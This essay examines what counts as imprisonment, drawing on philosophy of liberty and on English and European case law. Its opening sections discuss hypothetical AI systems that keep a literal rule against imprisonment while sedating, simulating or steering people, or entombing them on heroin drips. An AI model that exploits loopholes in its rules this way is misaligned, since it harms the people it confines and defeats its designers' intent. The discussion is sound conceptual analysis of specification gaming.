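# Imprisonment without walls: sedation, virtual confinement and restriction of options

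## What the rule "do not imprison" has to cover

Imprisonment ordinarily means shutting a person in a place they cannot leave, such as a prison cell or a locked ward. But people can lose the ability to leave even without locks. A doctor can sedate a patient, and a care home can disguise its exits so that residents stop looking for them. Judges and philosophers have long disagreed about which of these practices take away a person's liberty.

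The question has more recently come up in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Suppose developers give a very capable system the rule "do not imprison innocent people", and the system follows it literally by building no cells. It may still have another goal that is easier to achieve when people stay put. It could sedate them, place them in a simulated world that they take for the real one, steer their choices so that they never try to leave, or remove their alternatives one at a time until they can only stay. Whether the system has broken its rule depends on what "imprison" covers.

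### Heroin drips and ant hills

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an example in an interview with The Telegraph. According to HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans*, he said a network of machines commanded to keep humans safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". This would carry out the command in a narrow sense, since the coffins would protect people from accidents and heroin produces something that a careless designer might record as happiness. Armstrong argued that an AI will be under the controls its makers gave it, which may not be the controls they meant to give.

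Fiction described imprisonment by AI well before the research field did. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), a survey of real and imagined failures, lists the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which an AI imprisons humanity to end conflict, and finds the same goal in Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands". Williamson's robots have little need for prisons because, to guard people from harm, they forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of those who stay unhappy.

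Armstrong's picture contains two devices, a concrete coffin and a drip. The coffin is a prison by anyone's definition, and a rule against imprisonment would cover it. The drip is a harder case. If the person were on the drip in an ordinary bed in an unlocked room, they still would not go anywhere, even though nothing enclosed them. With the right dose, they would have no wish to get up.

One way to repair the rule is to add specific bans on coffins, sedation, simulated worlds and so on. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, gives a reason to doubt that anyone could finish such a list. Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far beyond human intelligence across the board, will probably have options that no human could have thought of, and that human concepts will fit those options awkwardly at best. He cannot illustrate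 this directly, since any example he came up with would be one a human had thought of. Instead, he asks what success would look like if ants had somehow managed to align humans with their interests, where "align" means that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts.

He answers with seven short invented memoirs by ant-aligned humans. In one, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and drop them beside ant colonies to spear. The ants could not have written a rule against this because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In other memoirs, the humans are under tighter controls. When they may only pass on information, a fungus kills the colonies while they fail to explain infectious disease. When they may act only in ways an ant would recognise, they cannot use an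 antifungal, but they can lead infected ants away from the colony and keep healthy ones from going near them.

Conitzer offers that last case as an example of too little help. It is also quarantine, and an ant cannot ask whether quarantine is a form of captivity. In a later memoir, the ant hill is a sacred concept that the humans may not modify, so they spread through the galaxy to defend the ants while the ants stay on Earth, unaware that other planets exist. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread too, even if their hills had to be slightly altered. He does not call their situation confinement, but on some accounts of freedom it would at least be a loss of liberty, even though nobody has shut the ants in. In the final memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that the question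 has a meaning, since ants who understood it would no longer be much like ants.

This argument applies less to imprisonment than the general claim suggests, at least at first. People have already thought of sedation, false surroundings and steering, and already do all of them to one another. These methods are borderline cases of a concept humans have, which is a different problem from falling outside every human concept. Conitzer himself allows that many alignment researchers may have a more modest AI in mind, one that is faster than people or better at engineering but not as far above them as they are above ants. A rule in human words might be quite effective for such a system. The ant argument applies most strongly to any methods that remain after the known ones are listed.

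### Edge, grasp and care

One objection to Armstrong is that a system clever enough to devise new ways of holding people should also be clever enough to know what people mean by "imprison". Today's language models mostly follow the intended meaning of instructions, unlike the machines in older accounts of AI, which take every word literally. If asked whether heroin coffins would be a good way to keep people safe and happy, they will answer no.

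That is a good reply to the worry about literal reading, but it leaves more unresolved than it may seem to, because people tend to conflate three questions: whether the concept has a clear boundary, whether the system understands it, and whether the system cares about it.

The reply is a strong argument that a system would understand the rule, at least for options that humans can describe. It doesn't show that the system would care about following the rule, since a kidnapper also knows what kidnapping is. Conitzer sets aside the question of caring from the start, so his argument would apply even to a system whose overriding goal was to obey.

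The rule's unclear edge is a different sort of problem because it lies in the concept of imprisonment, so a more intelligent reader could not remove it. Judges who know the precedents still disagree about who has lost their liberty. The UK Supreme Court took one view of supervised care in 2014 and departed from it in 2026. A system that understood the concept as well as those judges would face the same competing readings. It would need some way to choose between them, and if it cared only a little about the rule, it could choose the one that restricted it least.

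Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", a term modelled on computer science's name for the hardest problems in a class, because doing it really well would require resolving all the problems of philosophy. Armstrong (2014) had reached a similar view in *Smarter Than Us*, writing that programming a safe AI seems to require solving nearly all of moral philosophy (quoted in Goodreads, *Smarter Than Us Quotes*). A single rule about imprisonment surely requires less. Lawyers have spent a long time defining detention, and philosophers have spent longer defining freedom, and their work shows much of where the rule's boundary lies.

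### What the law counts as detention

In English law and the systems descended from it, completely restraining a person's movement without lawful authority is a civil wrong called false imprisonment. The restraint must be complete, so someone who blocks one road but leaves another open has not imprisoned anyone. False imprisonment does not require a cell or any involvement by the state.

European human rights law uses a different term, deprivation of liberty, from article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 5 allows a state to detain someone, but only in listed cases and by a procedure set down in law. The detained person has a right to have a court decide quickly whether the detention is lawful, and to claim compensation if it is not. The authorities need this legal basis and review under article 5 only when a restriction amounts to a deprivation of liberty.

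The list of permitted cases includes detaining people who have done nothing wrong, such as those who might spread an infectious disease and "persons of unsound mind", the Convention's phrase for people with a serious mental disorder. An AI that strictly followed the rule "do not imprison innocent people" would therefore refuse some detentions that European law allows, such as quarantine. To permit quarantine, a designer would have to write an exception, and the AI would have to judge when it applied.

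In *Storck v Germany* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights divided deprivation of liberty into three elements. Sales and Simler (2026) restate them in the UK Supreme Court judgment *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. The objective element is confinement to a particular restricted space for a material period. The subjective element is the absence of valid consent to that confinement. The third element, attribution, is the state's direct or indirect responsibility for the confinement.

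Sales and Simler call detention in a cell the paradigm case of imprisonment, though the courts have extended the idea to psychiatric hospitals and certain care institutions. Without a cell, every element of the idea needs interpreting. It is unclear how large a space can be before it no longer counts as restricted, or whether a sedated person's bed counts as a restricted space. It is also unclear how to treat consent from someone who is drugged, or who agrees to stay because they are mistaken about where they are.

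Attribution determines whether a state must answer under the Convention, which has very little to do with whether the person can leave. A private company might own the AI, with no state involved, but in practice this leaves a narrower gap than it first seems to. Northern Ireland's Mental Capacity Act 2016 takes its meaning of deprivation of liberty from article 5 and adds that it does not matter whether a public authority carries it out.

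A more serious limit is that article 5 protects physical liberty. It would be hard to apply to an AI that let everyone move about freely and controlled only what they chose to do. Other rights might apply, such as the article 8 right to respect for private, family and home life, but a breach of article 8 is not imprisonment. Anyone who thinks these people have still lost their freedom needs a broader idea of freedom than detention law provides.

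### Three accounts of freedom

We can use an ordinary case to compare them. Nadia works in an office, and at noon she can eat at her desk, cross the road to a café or take a sandwich to the park. Most days she is happy to eat at her desk. What would make her unfree in this choice?

On the account known as negative liberty, a person is unfree when somebody else puts an obstacle in her way. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher whose essay made the term standard, described this freedom as being able to "act unobstructed by others" (quoted in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*). If the manager locks the front door at noon, Nadia is unfree to go to the park, even if she was going to stay in anyway.

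*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit, compares Berlin's idea of freedom with that of Thomas Hobbes, who wrote three centuries earlier. Unlike Berlin, Hobbes thought that a hindrance takes away freedom only if it blocks what a person actually wants to do. He also counted natural obstacles, such as a storm that keeps Nadia indoors, while Berlin counted only the actions of other people.

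Berlin objected to the part about wants, and Pettit calls the objection devastating. If only a blocked wish makes a person unfree, then a prisoner can free himself by learning to like prison. Philosophers call a preference that has shrunk to fit a person's options an adaptive preference. The objection matters a great deal for powerful AI, because an AI could change the prisoner's preferences for him. In another line from the Goodreads collection, Armstrong predicts that an AI will be "compelled to change our preferences to best reach its goal". Under Hobbes's definition, people would still be free after a system drugged them into contentment.

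Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner defend freedom as non-domination, also called republican liberty, which they trace back to the Roman republic. On this view, a person is unfree if they are subject to someone else's power to interfere, even if that power is never used. Pettit's definition, as Hamilton gives it, is that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. On the negative account the slave is free, because nobody obstructs them, and defenders of non-domination take this to show that the negative account has missed something.

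Suppose the manager in Nadia's office has never interfered with anyone's lunch but could cancel a break on a whim, with no appeal. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit agrees that the doors must be open, but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can close them at will, and the manager has that power over Nadia's break. If Nadia had a contract that guaranteed the break and a tribunal that enforced it, the manager could no longer interfere with impunity. On Pettit's account, this would make her freer even if her actual lunches stayed the same, though defenders of negative liberty dispute that.

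Options-based accounts instead measure how much a person can do. Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter stay close to negative liberty by looking at what other people prevent, but they add up the results across everything a person might do to get an overall amount of freedom. The economist Amartya Sen looks at what people are really able to do and be, whatever the source of the obstacle, and criticises fellow economists for confusing freedom of choice with getting what one prefers. If Nadia's firm opens a canteen, she has a fourth option, and an options-based account can count the gain directly. There is a separate technical literature on how to count options and whether a good one should weigh more than a dull one.

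### Removing, replacing and misrepresenting

Pettit distinguishes three ways an agent can interfere with a choice, and not all of them require a locked door. The agent can remove an option, as the manager does by locking the building. The agent can replace an option by attaching a penalty or other burden to it. If the manager docks an hour's pay from anyone who goes to the park, "go to the park" becomes "go to the park and lose an hour's pay". Or the agent can misrepresent an option, by lying about whether it is available or by manipulating how the person understands it. The manager could keep Nadia indoors this way by telling her that the café is shut when it is open.

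Hobbes counted only the removal of an option as a loss of freedom. Steiner and Carter also hold that freedom depends on what others prevent, but they have an answer to the case of the docked pay. They say that Nadia can still go to the park or keep her full wages, but she can no longer do both, and losing that combination reduces her overall freedom. Pettit notes that philosophers have argued about how far this answer works.

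The verdicts on Nadia come out as follows. The columns for Hobbes, Berlin and non-domination apply the comparison that Pettit draws.

| What happens at noon | Hobbes | Berlin | Non-domination | Options-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager locks the doors; Nadia wanted to stay in | Free | Unfree | Unfree | Fewer options |
| A storm keeps her in; she wanted to go out | Unfree | Unable, but not unfree | Unable, but not dominated | Fewer options, at least for Sen |
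| The manager docks pay for going out | Free | Unfree | Unfree | One option is worse, or one combination is gone |
| The manager lies about the café | Free | Unfree | Unfree | The same options, one of them hidden from her |
| The manager does nothing, but could cancel any break at will | Free | Free | Unfree | The same options |
| The firm opens a canteen | No change | No change | No change | More options |

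In Pettit's account, a hindrance reduces a person's freedom even when it is morally right or the person welcomes it. A well-meaning AI can therefore make someone less free, though its good intentions may be a defence to the charge of having wronged them. The exception is a hindrance that the person controls. If Nadia asks a colleague to look after her purse at lunchtime so that she will save money, and the colleague hands it back whenever she asks, she is still in charge. This control is the nearest philosophical equivalent to valid legal consent, and it is stricter than contentment, because people on a heroin drip may welcome it without having any power to stop it.

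Most ways of holding people without a cell fit a category on Pettit's list. Taking away alternatives one by one is gradual removal. A simulated world misrepresents every option, including leaving, since its inhabitants do not know that an outside world exists. Steering is often a mild kind of misrepresentation, but some of it only changes the order in which a person learns true facts, and it is doubtful whether that belongs on the list.

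Sedation is awkward to classify because it leaves every option in place but takes away the person's capacity to choose any of them. Pettit holds that someone who lacks the capacity for a choice is not even a candidate for freedom in it, but he has mainly natural limits in mind. When another agent causes the incapacity with a drug, it seems better to count this as removing all the options at once.

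## Locke's locked room: captives who do not know or do not mind

Someone under heavy sedation cannot choose to leave, but other captives are awake and do not want to. John Locke described the best-known example in the late seventeenth century, in *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*. Somebody carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has been longing to see. He wakes, is delighted with the company and stays gladly. Locke does not say whether the man ever learns about the lock, and his conclusion does not depend on it.

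Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man in the locked room stays voluntarily, since he prefers staying to going. Yet the man is not at liberty, because he could not go if he preferred to. Whether an act is voluntary depends on whether the person prefers it. Liberty, as Locke defines it, is the power to do something or refrain from it, whichever the mind prefers, so it also depends on the option the person turned down. Locke's other example is a paralysed man who sits still voluntarily, because he would rather sit than move, though he could not get up.

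Both ideas are useful. Suppose the man had promised to visit his sister that evening. She could fairly blame him for not coming, because he would have stayed even with the door open. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that people can be responsible for things they could not have avoided. But the man's hosts still locked him in, however much he enjoyed the company.

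Locke's definition of liberty has a gap that a captor could use. He held that present uneasiness moves people to act, and that a person content with his condition will not stir, even if you convince him that something better is available. A captor who could keep the man free of all uneasiness would therefore not need to lock the door. The man would never leave, yet by Locke's definition he would be at liberty, since he could walk out if he preferred to. Locke also thought it absurd to ask whether people are free to will what they will, so he has little basis for objecting to a captor, human or AI, who acts on a person's will instead of locking him in.

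### A closed door that nobody pushes

Hobbes, writing a few decades earlier, would have called Locke's man free, though this is not obvious from his general definition of liberty. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), he defines liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion, and he says that even water lacks liberty when banks hold it in. The walls of Locke's room hold the man in the same way, whether or not he wants to leave.

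Hobbes tied a person's freedom to what that person wants. In a dispute with Hobbes, Bishop John Bramhall asked about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis, unaware that someone has closed the door of the court. Hobbes replied that the closed door is "no impediment to him" until he has a will to play, a passage Pettit (2009) quotes in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*. Pomona College's *History of Modern Philosophy Spring 2025* (2025) explains that, on Hobbes's view, people can also act freely even if factors outside their control caused them to will what they do.

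This has some appeal, because it would be odd to call people unfree on account of each locked door they pass and don't want to open.

Berlin's objection, that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, also corrected his own earlier view. In the first version of his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), he had described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He withdrew this in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), and added that freedom depends partly on what the open doors lead to. This addition answers the problem of the passers-by, who lose very little when a broom cupboard is locked.

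Pettit's lecture sets out the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Suppose a captive can stay or leave, and P stands for probability. On Hobbes's view, the captive is more likely to be free the lower this total is:

P(he stays) × P(interference if he stays) + P(he leaves) × P(interference if he tries to leave)

In Locke's room nobody would interfere with the man's staying, so the first product is zero. The lock would certainly stop him from leaving, so the second product equals the chance that he tries to leave. If that chance is one half, the total is 0.5. Once he is so fond of the company that he is sure to stay, the total falls to zero, although the lock has not changed. Berlin ignores the man's inclinations and requires the probability of interference to be low for each option separately. The probability of interference with leaving is still 1.

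### Flattering the jailer

In "The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference", a 2011 article in the journal *Ethics*, Pettit turned Berlin's argument against Berlin. The 2009 lecture has the same reasoning in brief. Applied to a locked room, it goes like this:

1. A jailer can open or shut the door at will, and intends to shut it if the captive tries to leave.
2. On Berlin's view the captive is unfree, because one of his doors is closed.
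3. If the jailer came to like the captive and was happy to let him go, every door would be open, and on Berlin's view the captive would be free.
4. So the captive could make himself free by flattering and placating the jailer.
5. But that is absurd. Nobody becomes free by toadying, just as nobody becomes free by learning to like prison.
6. So open doors are not enough for freedom. There must also be no jailer with the power to shut them.

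The argument depends mostly on step 5, but the comparison in that step is weaker than it looks. A prisoner who learns to love his cell has changed only himself, while one who charms the jailer could now get out if he walked to the door. Anyone who denies that the second prisoner has gained freedom has to explain what he has gained instead.

John Danaher (2013), in *Freedom*, accepts the argument about adapted desires but finds the absurdity in this one less compelling. He looks for support in an example Pettit takes from Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century writer on women's rights. She described wives who had to charm their husbands because law and custom let them act only with a husband's permission. A wife who did this well might never face interference, yet it seems wrong to call her free. But people also ingratiate themselves harmlessly. Someone who is especially pleasant to a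 friend in the hope of joining her on a weekend hike might gain an option without becoming anyone's subject.

Pettit's explanation, as Danaher reports it, is that the wife needs her husband's permission for everything she does, whereas the hiker does not depend on the friend in that way. This is surely the right difference, but the argument was supposed to prove that needing permission takes away freedom. A reader who did not already believe that would have no reason to find step 5 absurd.

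Defenders of negative liberty can also agree that a captive who flatters his jailer is worse off, without giving up their own account. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) argue that the captive loses a combination of options, as in Carter's example of an employer who docks pay. He can insult the jailer or leave, but he cannot insult the jailer and then leave. They also count possible interference, weighted by how likely it would be if the person tried to act. The jailer's good mood may pass, so the captive is less free than someone who has no jailer.

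The remaining dispute is quite narrow. Pettit wants the probability of interference to be low both if the jailer is friendly and if he is hostile. Flattery lowers it only in the friendly case. Carter and Shnayderman would multiply the probability in the hostile case by the chance that the jailer turns hostile. If that chance is one in a thousand, they will say that the captive has lost very little freedom, while Pettit will say that the captive is still in the jailer's power.

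Carter and Shnayderman argue that a theory of freedom should not ignore how likely interference is. A married man's wife could stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, he is as unfree as a slave, and so is everybody else. Their main target here is a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini, who count any such possibility as a loss of freedom. Pettit can answer that the wife would face punishment, and that he counts only a power to interfere with impunity. Carter and Shnayderman reply that some group might always seize the state and gain impunity that way, so no one would ever be free on Pettit's account either.

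The ingratiation argument doesn't follow from Berlin's premises as directly as Pettit suggests. A reader can deny that a prisoner becomes free by learning to be content and still think that one who talks his way out has gained some freedom. The argument is better at showing what people find objectionable about depending on someone's favour than at showing that Berlin contradicted himself.

### Captives who never find out

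Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that people in someone's power are dominated even if they have no idea of it. Someone who finds out years later will recognise that she was badly placed at the time, even though she felt nothing. The dominating party, however, must know about its power, because an agent cannot use at will a power it does not know it has. If the wind had slammed Locke's door shut and nobody outside had noticed, the man would have been just as stuck, but nobody would have dominated him.

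Pettit contrasts this with Niko Kolodny's view that the more basic complaint is subordination, or ranking beneath another person. As Pettit reads him, subordination requires the weaker party to register the stronger party's power in some way. A captive who suspects nothing would not be subordinated, so any complaint on their behalf would have to be about something else.

Judges have faced a similar question in claims for false imprisonment. In *Herring v Boyle* (1834), a mother came to collect her young son from boarding school for the Christmas holidays, but the schoolmaster refused to let him go until she paid his fees. The boy's claim failed in the Court of Exchequer because there was no evidence that he knew of the refusal, and nobody had done anything in his presence to restrain him.

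The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in *Meering v Grahame-White Aviation* (1919). An aircraft company suspected Meering, an employee, of stealing varnish. Two of the company's policemen brought him to its offices, where he agreed to wait because he believed they wanted him to give evidence. He did not know that they were standing by to stop him if he tried to leave. A majority of the court held that this was imprisonment. Lord Justice Atkin said that a person could be imprisoned while asleep, drunk or unconscious, or by being locked in a room without knowing it. He added that captors might try to convince a man that he was free while boasting to others that they had him locked up.

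The same question came up in the House of Lords in *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988). The army suspected Margaret Murray, who lived in Belfast, of helping the IRA. According to LawTeacher's *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (2018), soldiers arrived at 7 am, gathered everyone in the house into one room and searched it, but did not tell Murray she was under arrest until 7.30. They released her at 9.35.

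She lost, because the Lords thought it reasonable for the soldiers to delay the formal words until they had made the house safe. They also thought she must have known from 7 o'clock that she could not leave, so the outcome did not depend on whether someone can be falsely imprisoned without knowing it. Lord Griffiths still addressed that question and agreed with Atkin. He refused to make knowledge or harm a condition of the wrong, because the law "attaches supreme importance to the liberty of the individual".

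He declined to follow the American rule. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, requires that the captive knew of the confinement or was harmed by it. If Locke's man went home without ever trying the door, he would have no claim under that rule, but he could have one in England. The American rule keeps trivial claims out of court, but it also lets a captor avoid liability by hiding the confinement well, so long as nobody gets hurt.

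English law gives that captor nearly the same advantage on damages. Lord Griffiths said that someone who neither knew of the imprisonment nor suffered harm can normally expect only nominal damages, a token sum that marks the wrong. Captives who know they are imprisoned can also receive only nominal damages, for another reason. Inner Temple Library's *Regina (Lumba (Congo)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) summarises a ruling on foreign prisoners whom the government had detained unlawfully. The government had falsely imprisoned them, but it could and would have detained them lawfully if it had used its power properly, so they had lost nothing and were due only nominal damages.

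The trial judge in *Bostridge v Oxleas NHS Foundation Trust*, a later case about a psychiatric patient, rejected the argument that a person deprived of liberty must always receive more than a token sum. Irish law may be moving in a different direction. *Damages and the essence of false imprisonment* discusses a 2022 judgment in which Mr Justice Hogan of the Irish Supreme Court appears to favour substantial damages for every false imprisonment, subject to one important caveat.

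English judges therefore decide whether someone has been imprisoned much as Locke would, but they set damages more as Hobbes might. A captor who confines people without their knowledge, and does them no other harm, still commits false imprisonment but may owe them almost nothing. A court can add exemplary damages to punish the captor, but only in certain kinds of case.

### When the captor shaped the preference

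The idea of adaptive preferences owes most to Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, whose *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from a deliberate effort to want less, like the one the Stoics recommended, because the fox does not notice his preference changing. He also distinguished it from learning. People who have tried both town and country and prefer the country will usually keep that preference when a house in town comes up, whereas a preference that only reflects a lack of options tends to reverse when the options return. This gave Elster a useful test. If someone wants to do something and is free not to do it, necessity cannot have produced the want.

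Locke's man clearly has his own reasons for wanting to stay. He longed for this company before anyone locked the door, and he would stay if it were opened. His hosts took away his liberty, but they exploited a preference he already had, so there is no reason to discount it. A man who has come to love the room after ten years inside is harder to judge. Opening the door would provide some evidence, but his staying would not prove that the preference was his own, because he might stay out of habit or fear.

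The case for discounting a preference seems strongest when the confiner produced it, gains from it and got around the captive's own judgement to do so, for instance with a drug or by making sure that he never heard about life outside. A captor should not be able to cite a wish as a justification after manufacturing it. The law treats consent in a similar way, since a person who obtains it by fraud generally cannot rely on it. (Whether mere contentment can count as consent is a separate question, which has come up mostly in cases about supervised care.)

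Many people find it insulting to set aside a person's wish because bad circumstances produced it, and with some reason. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to how readily others dismiss disabled people's reports that their lives go well as mere adaptation to misfortune. Uma Narayan wrote about veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi who had thought about the practice, disliking parts of it and valuing others. Outsiders who took them for dupes had underestimated them. The argument is also dangerous in practice, because a captor can use it. Anyone with the authority to set aside a wish to stay on this ground could also set aside a wish to leave.

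Locke's distinction between staying willingly and being free to leave removes much of this conflict. The man's friends can believe that he wants to stay and still object to the lock, since he can stay with the door unlocked. His sincerity becomes a problem only if he would come to harm outside or if he asked for the lock himself. Then somebody has to decide how far to trust what he says he wants.

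## An island, a curfew and a frozen bank account: restriction by degrees

Locke's man was confined because his hosts had locked the only door. Most restrictions are less complete. An official may close one road out of several, or keep someone at home for part of each day. A government may let a person travel anywhere but freeze the money they need for the fare. Judges have had to decide how restricted a person must be to count as imprisoned, and they have reached different answers under English common law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

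### A blocked footway

A bridge company fenced off part of the public footway on Hammersmith Bridge, in London, and sold seats there for a boat race. A man named Bird insisted on walking through. He climbed the fence while Jones, the company's clerk, pulled at his coat. Jones then posted two policemen to stop him going further. Bird could still go back and cross the bridge by the carriageway, but he refused. He stood there for about half an hour, then tried to force his way past, assaulting Jones, and the police took him into custody.

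In *Bird v Jones* (1845), the Queen's Bench held by three to one that Bird was not yet a prisoner during that half hour. Mr Justice Patteson accepted that even a brief restraint could be imprisonment, but he held that this one was not complete because Bird was free to stay where he was or go another way. Blocking the footway might still have been some other wrong.

Mr Justice Coleridge thought a prison could be large or small, could move, and could have limits that nobody could see or touch, "but a boundary it must have". He imagined houses whose only exit is onto a street. If someone walls up both ends of the street during the night, the residents are prisoners. If only one end is walled up, they are not, even if armed men stop them climbing over the wall, because they can leave by the other end.

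Lord Denman, the Chief Justice, dissented. He could not see why it mattered that a man could do something else if somebody was stopping him from doing what he had a right to do. He argued that a man in a locked room is still a prisoner if he could escape through a window, by wading through water, or by a route so long that his business would suffer. Denman rightly saw that the majority did not say how bad the remaining way out could be. But he also took imprisonment to mean any restraint of a person by force, so a policeman who wrongly turned back a pedestrian would have imprisoned him. Coleridge avoided this by separating imprisonment from "mere loss of freedom". Berlin would have called Bird unfree to use the footway, and Coleridge could have agreed without calling him a prisoner.

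### A corner of Asinara

In *Guzzardi v. Italy* (1980), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man confined to an area much larger than a cell. Italian prosecutors had charged Michele Guzzardi, a suspected Mafia member, with helping to kidnap a businessman. The law did not let them hold him for more than two years before trial. On the day that limit expired, in February 1975, police took him from prison in Milan to Asinara, an island off Sardinia, where a court had ordered him to live under "special supervision". He stayed until July 1976.

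Guzzardi's part of Asinara covered no more than 2.5 of the island's 50 square kilometres, and a prison took up most of the rest. His area had no fence. He had to stay indoors from 10 pm to 7 am, report to the police twice a day, and tell them whom he was going to telephone. He needed permission for each trip to Sardinia or the mainland, and police went with him. About two hundred other people lived on the island, nearly all of them in a village he could not enter. They were allowed to visit his hamlet but rarely did, so apart from his family he mostly saw policemen and other suspects.

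On the other hand, his wife and son lived with him for fourteen months of his stay, nobody read his letters, and he could move freely around his area all day. The Italian government pointed out that many ordinary districts are smaller than 2.5 square kilometres. It argued that freedom depends less on how much space people have than on how they can use it.

The judges thought this argument had some force, but found by eleven votes to seven that Italy had deprived Guzzardi of his liberty. They said the difference between depriving someone of liberty and restricting it is "merely one of degree or intensity, and not one of nature or substance". To tell them apart, a court should start from the person's concrete situation and weigh the type, duration, effects and manner of the restriction. This is the multifactorial test, which Sales and Simler took up again in 2026 for people in supervised care.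 The majority accepted that no single feature of life on Asinara would have been enough, but relied on all the features in combination and compared the result to an open prison.

The list of factors came from *Engel v The Netherlands* (1976), a case about punishments for Dutch soldiers. The court held that locking a soldier in a cell day and night deprived him of liberty, but confining him to barracks during his off-duty hours did not, because his life stayed close to ordinary army life. It added that a measure acceptable for a soldier might deprive a civilian of liberty. The test therefore depends partly on the life a person would otherwise be leading.

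The Italian authorities then moved Guzzardi to Force, a small district on the mainland, under the same court order and with the same kinds of duties. He complained about Force as well, but the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened applications at the time, found that Italy was only restricting his movement there. The order had hardly changed, so the difference must have come from the place. It is hard to tell which part of the difference mattered most, because he gained both space and ordinary neighbours when he left Asinara.

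The majority's weakest argument seems to be that Italian officials themselves had doubts about Asinara, had looked into improving it, and had stopped sending people there in 1977. This suggests that the conditions embarrassed the officials, but it is weak evidence of how confined Guzzardi was.

Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of the seven dissenters, thought Italy had banished Guzzardi rather than imprisoned him. Freedom of movement and the choice of where to live are protected by a separate agreement, Protocol No. 4, which Italy had not ratified. Stretching article 5 to cover banishment would therefore, in his view, hold Italy to an obligation it had not accepted. He also found it absurd that Italy could lawfully have kept Guzzardi in prison on suspicion of kidnapping, yet had broken the Convention by treating him more gently. The absurdity is real, but it comes from the list of reasons for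 which article 5 allows detention, so it does not help to decide whether Guzzardi was detained.

### Counting the hours

British judges had to apply this test to people living in ordinary flats. Under a 2005 Act, the Home Secretary could impose a "control order" on someone she reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism, without charging them. The order could include a curfew, an electronic tag and limits on whom the person met, and anyone who broke it could go to prison for up to five years. But the Act did not let her impose an order that deprived someone of liberty under article 5. Only a court could do that, and only after the government had formally suspended part of the article. The Home Secretary therefore needed to know how long a curfew could be before it deprived someone of liberty.

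In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. JJ and others* (2007), a House of Lords case, six men had to stay in one-bedroom flats for 18 hours a day. They could go out between 10 am and 4 pm, but only within an area of the city of up to 72 square kilometres. The Home Office had moved all but one of them to areas where they knew nobody. Anyone who wanted to visit had to send the Home Office their name, address, date of birth and a photograph, and few people asked to visit. The men could not use mobile phones or the internet, and police could search the flats at any time.

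The Lords held by three to two that the orders deprived the men of their liberty. Lord Bingham thought the men were, in practice, in solitary confinement for most of each day, and that the Home Office regulated their lives as fully as a prison would. Lord Hoffmann disagreed and said that describing such a man as a prisoner was an "extravagant metaphor". The man could cook his own food, walk the streets of a London borough, go to the shops and attend his mosque.

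Bingham considered how different the men's lives under the orders were from the lives they would otherwise have led, and Hoffmann considered how similar they were to life in prison. A life can be very different from both, so the two judges could agree on every fact about these men and still disagree about the answer.

Lord Brown, who agreed with Bingham about the result, wanted to give the Home Secretary a specific figure and proposed 16 hours a day as the absolute limit for a long-term curfew. In two related appeals, the Lords accepted shorter curfews. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. E and Another*, they upheld a 12-hour curfew on a man known as E, partly because he could receive some visitors and go anywhere he liked outside curfew hours. According to the UKSC Blog, they also found that a 14-hour curfew did not deprive another man, AF, of his liberty.

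Brown's 16-hour figure did not last long. The UK Supreme Court's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AP* (2010) concerned an Ethiopian man with a curfew of exactly 16 hours. The Home Secretary had moved him from London to a town about 150 miles away to separate him from suspected extremists. Some days he spoke to nobody except in short phone calls to his family and solicitors. The trial judge held that the curfew and the isolation together deprived the man of his liberty, but said he would have decided otherwise if the man had still been in London. The Court of Appeal reversed the judge's decision, and the Supreme Court restored it.

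Brown wrote the main judgment and abandoned the idea that the length of a curfew could settle the matter. For curfews of between 14 and 18 hours, he said, other restrictions could decide the outcome, although with a 16-hour curfew they would have to be unusually destructive. He admitted that hours of curfew and degrees of isolation were "essentially incommensurable", meaning that no common scale could measure both. The court also held that judges should consider the circumstances of the particular family. AP's mother looked after three grandchildren and had never left London alone, so she could not easily visit. The same order might not have deprived a man of his liberty if his relatives had been richer or more mobile.

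### A prisoner from eleven to seven

In *R (Jalloh) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that an eight-hour curfew, mostly while people are asleep, was false imprisonment, though such a curfew looks trivial if a 14-hour one is only a restriction.

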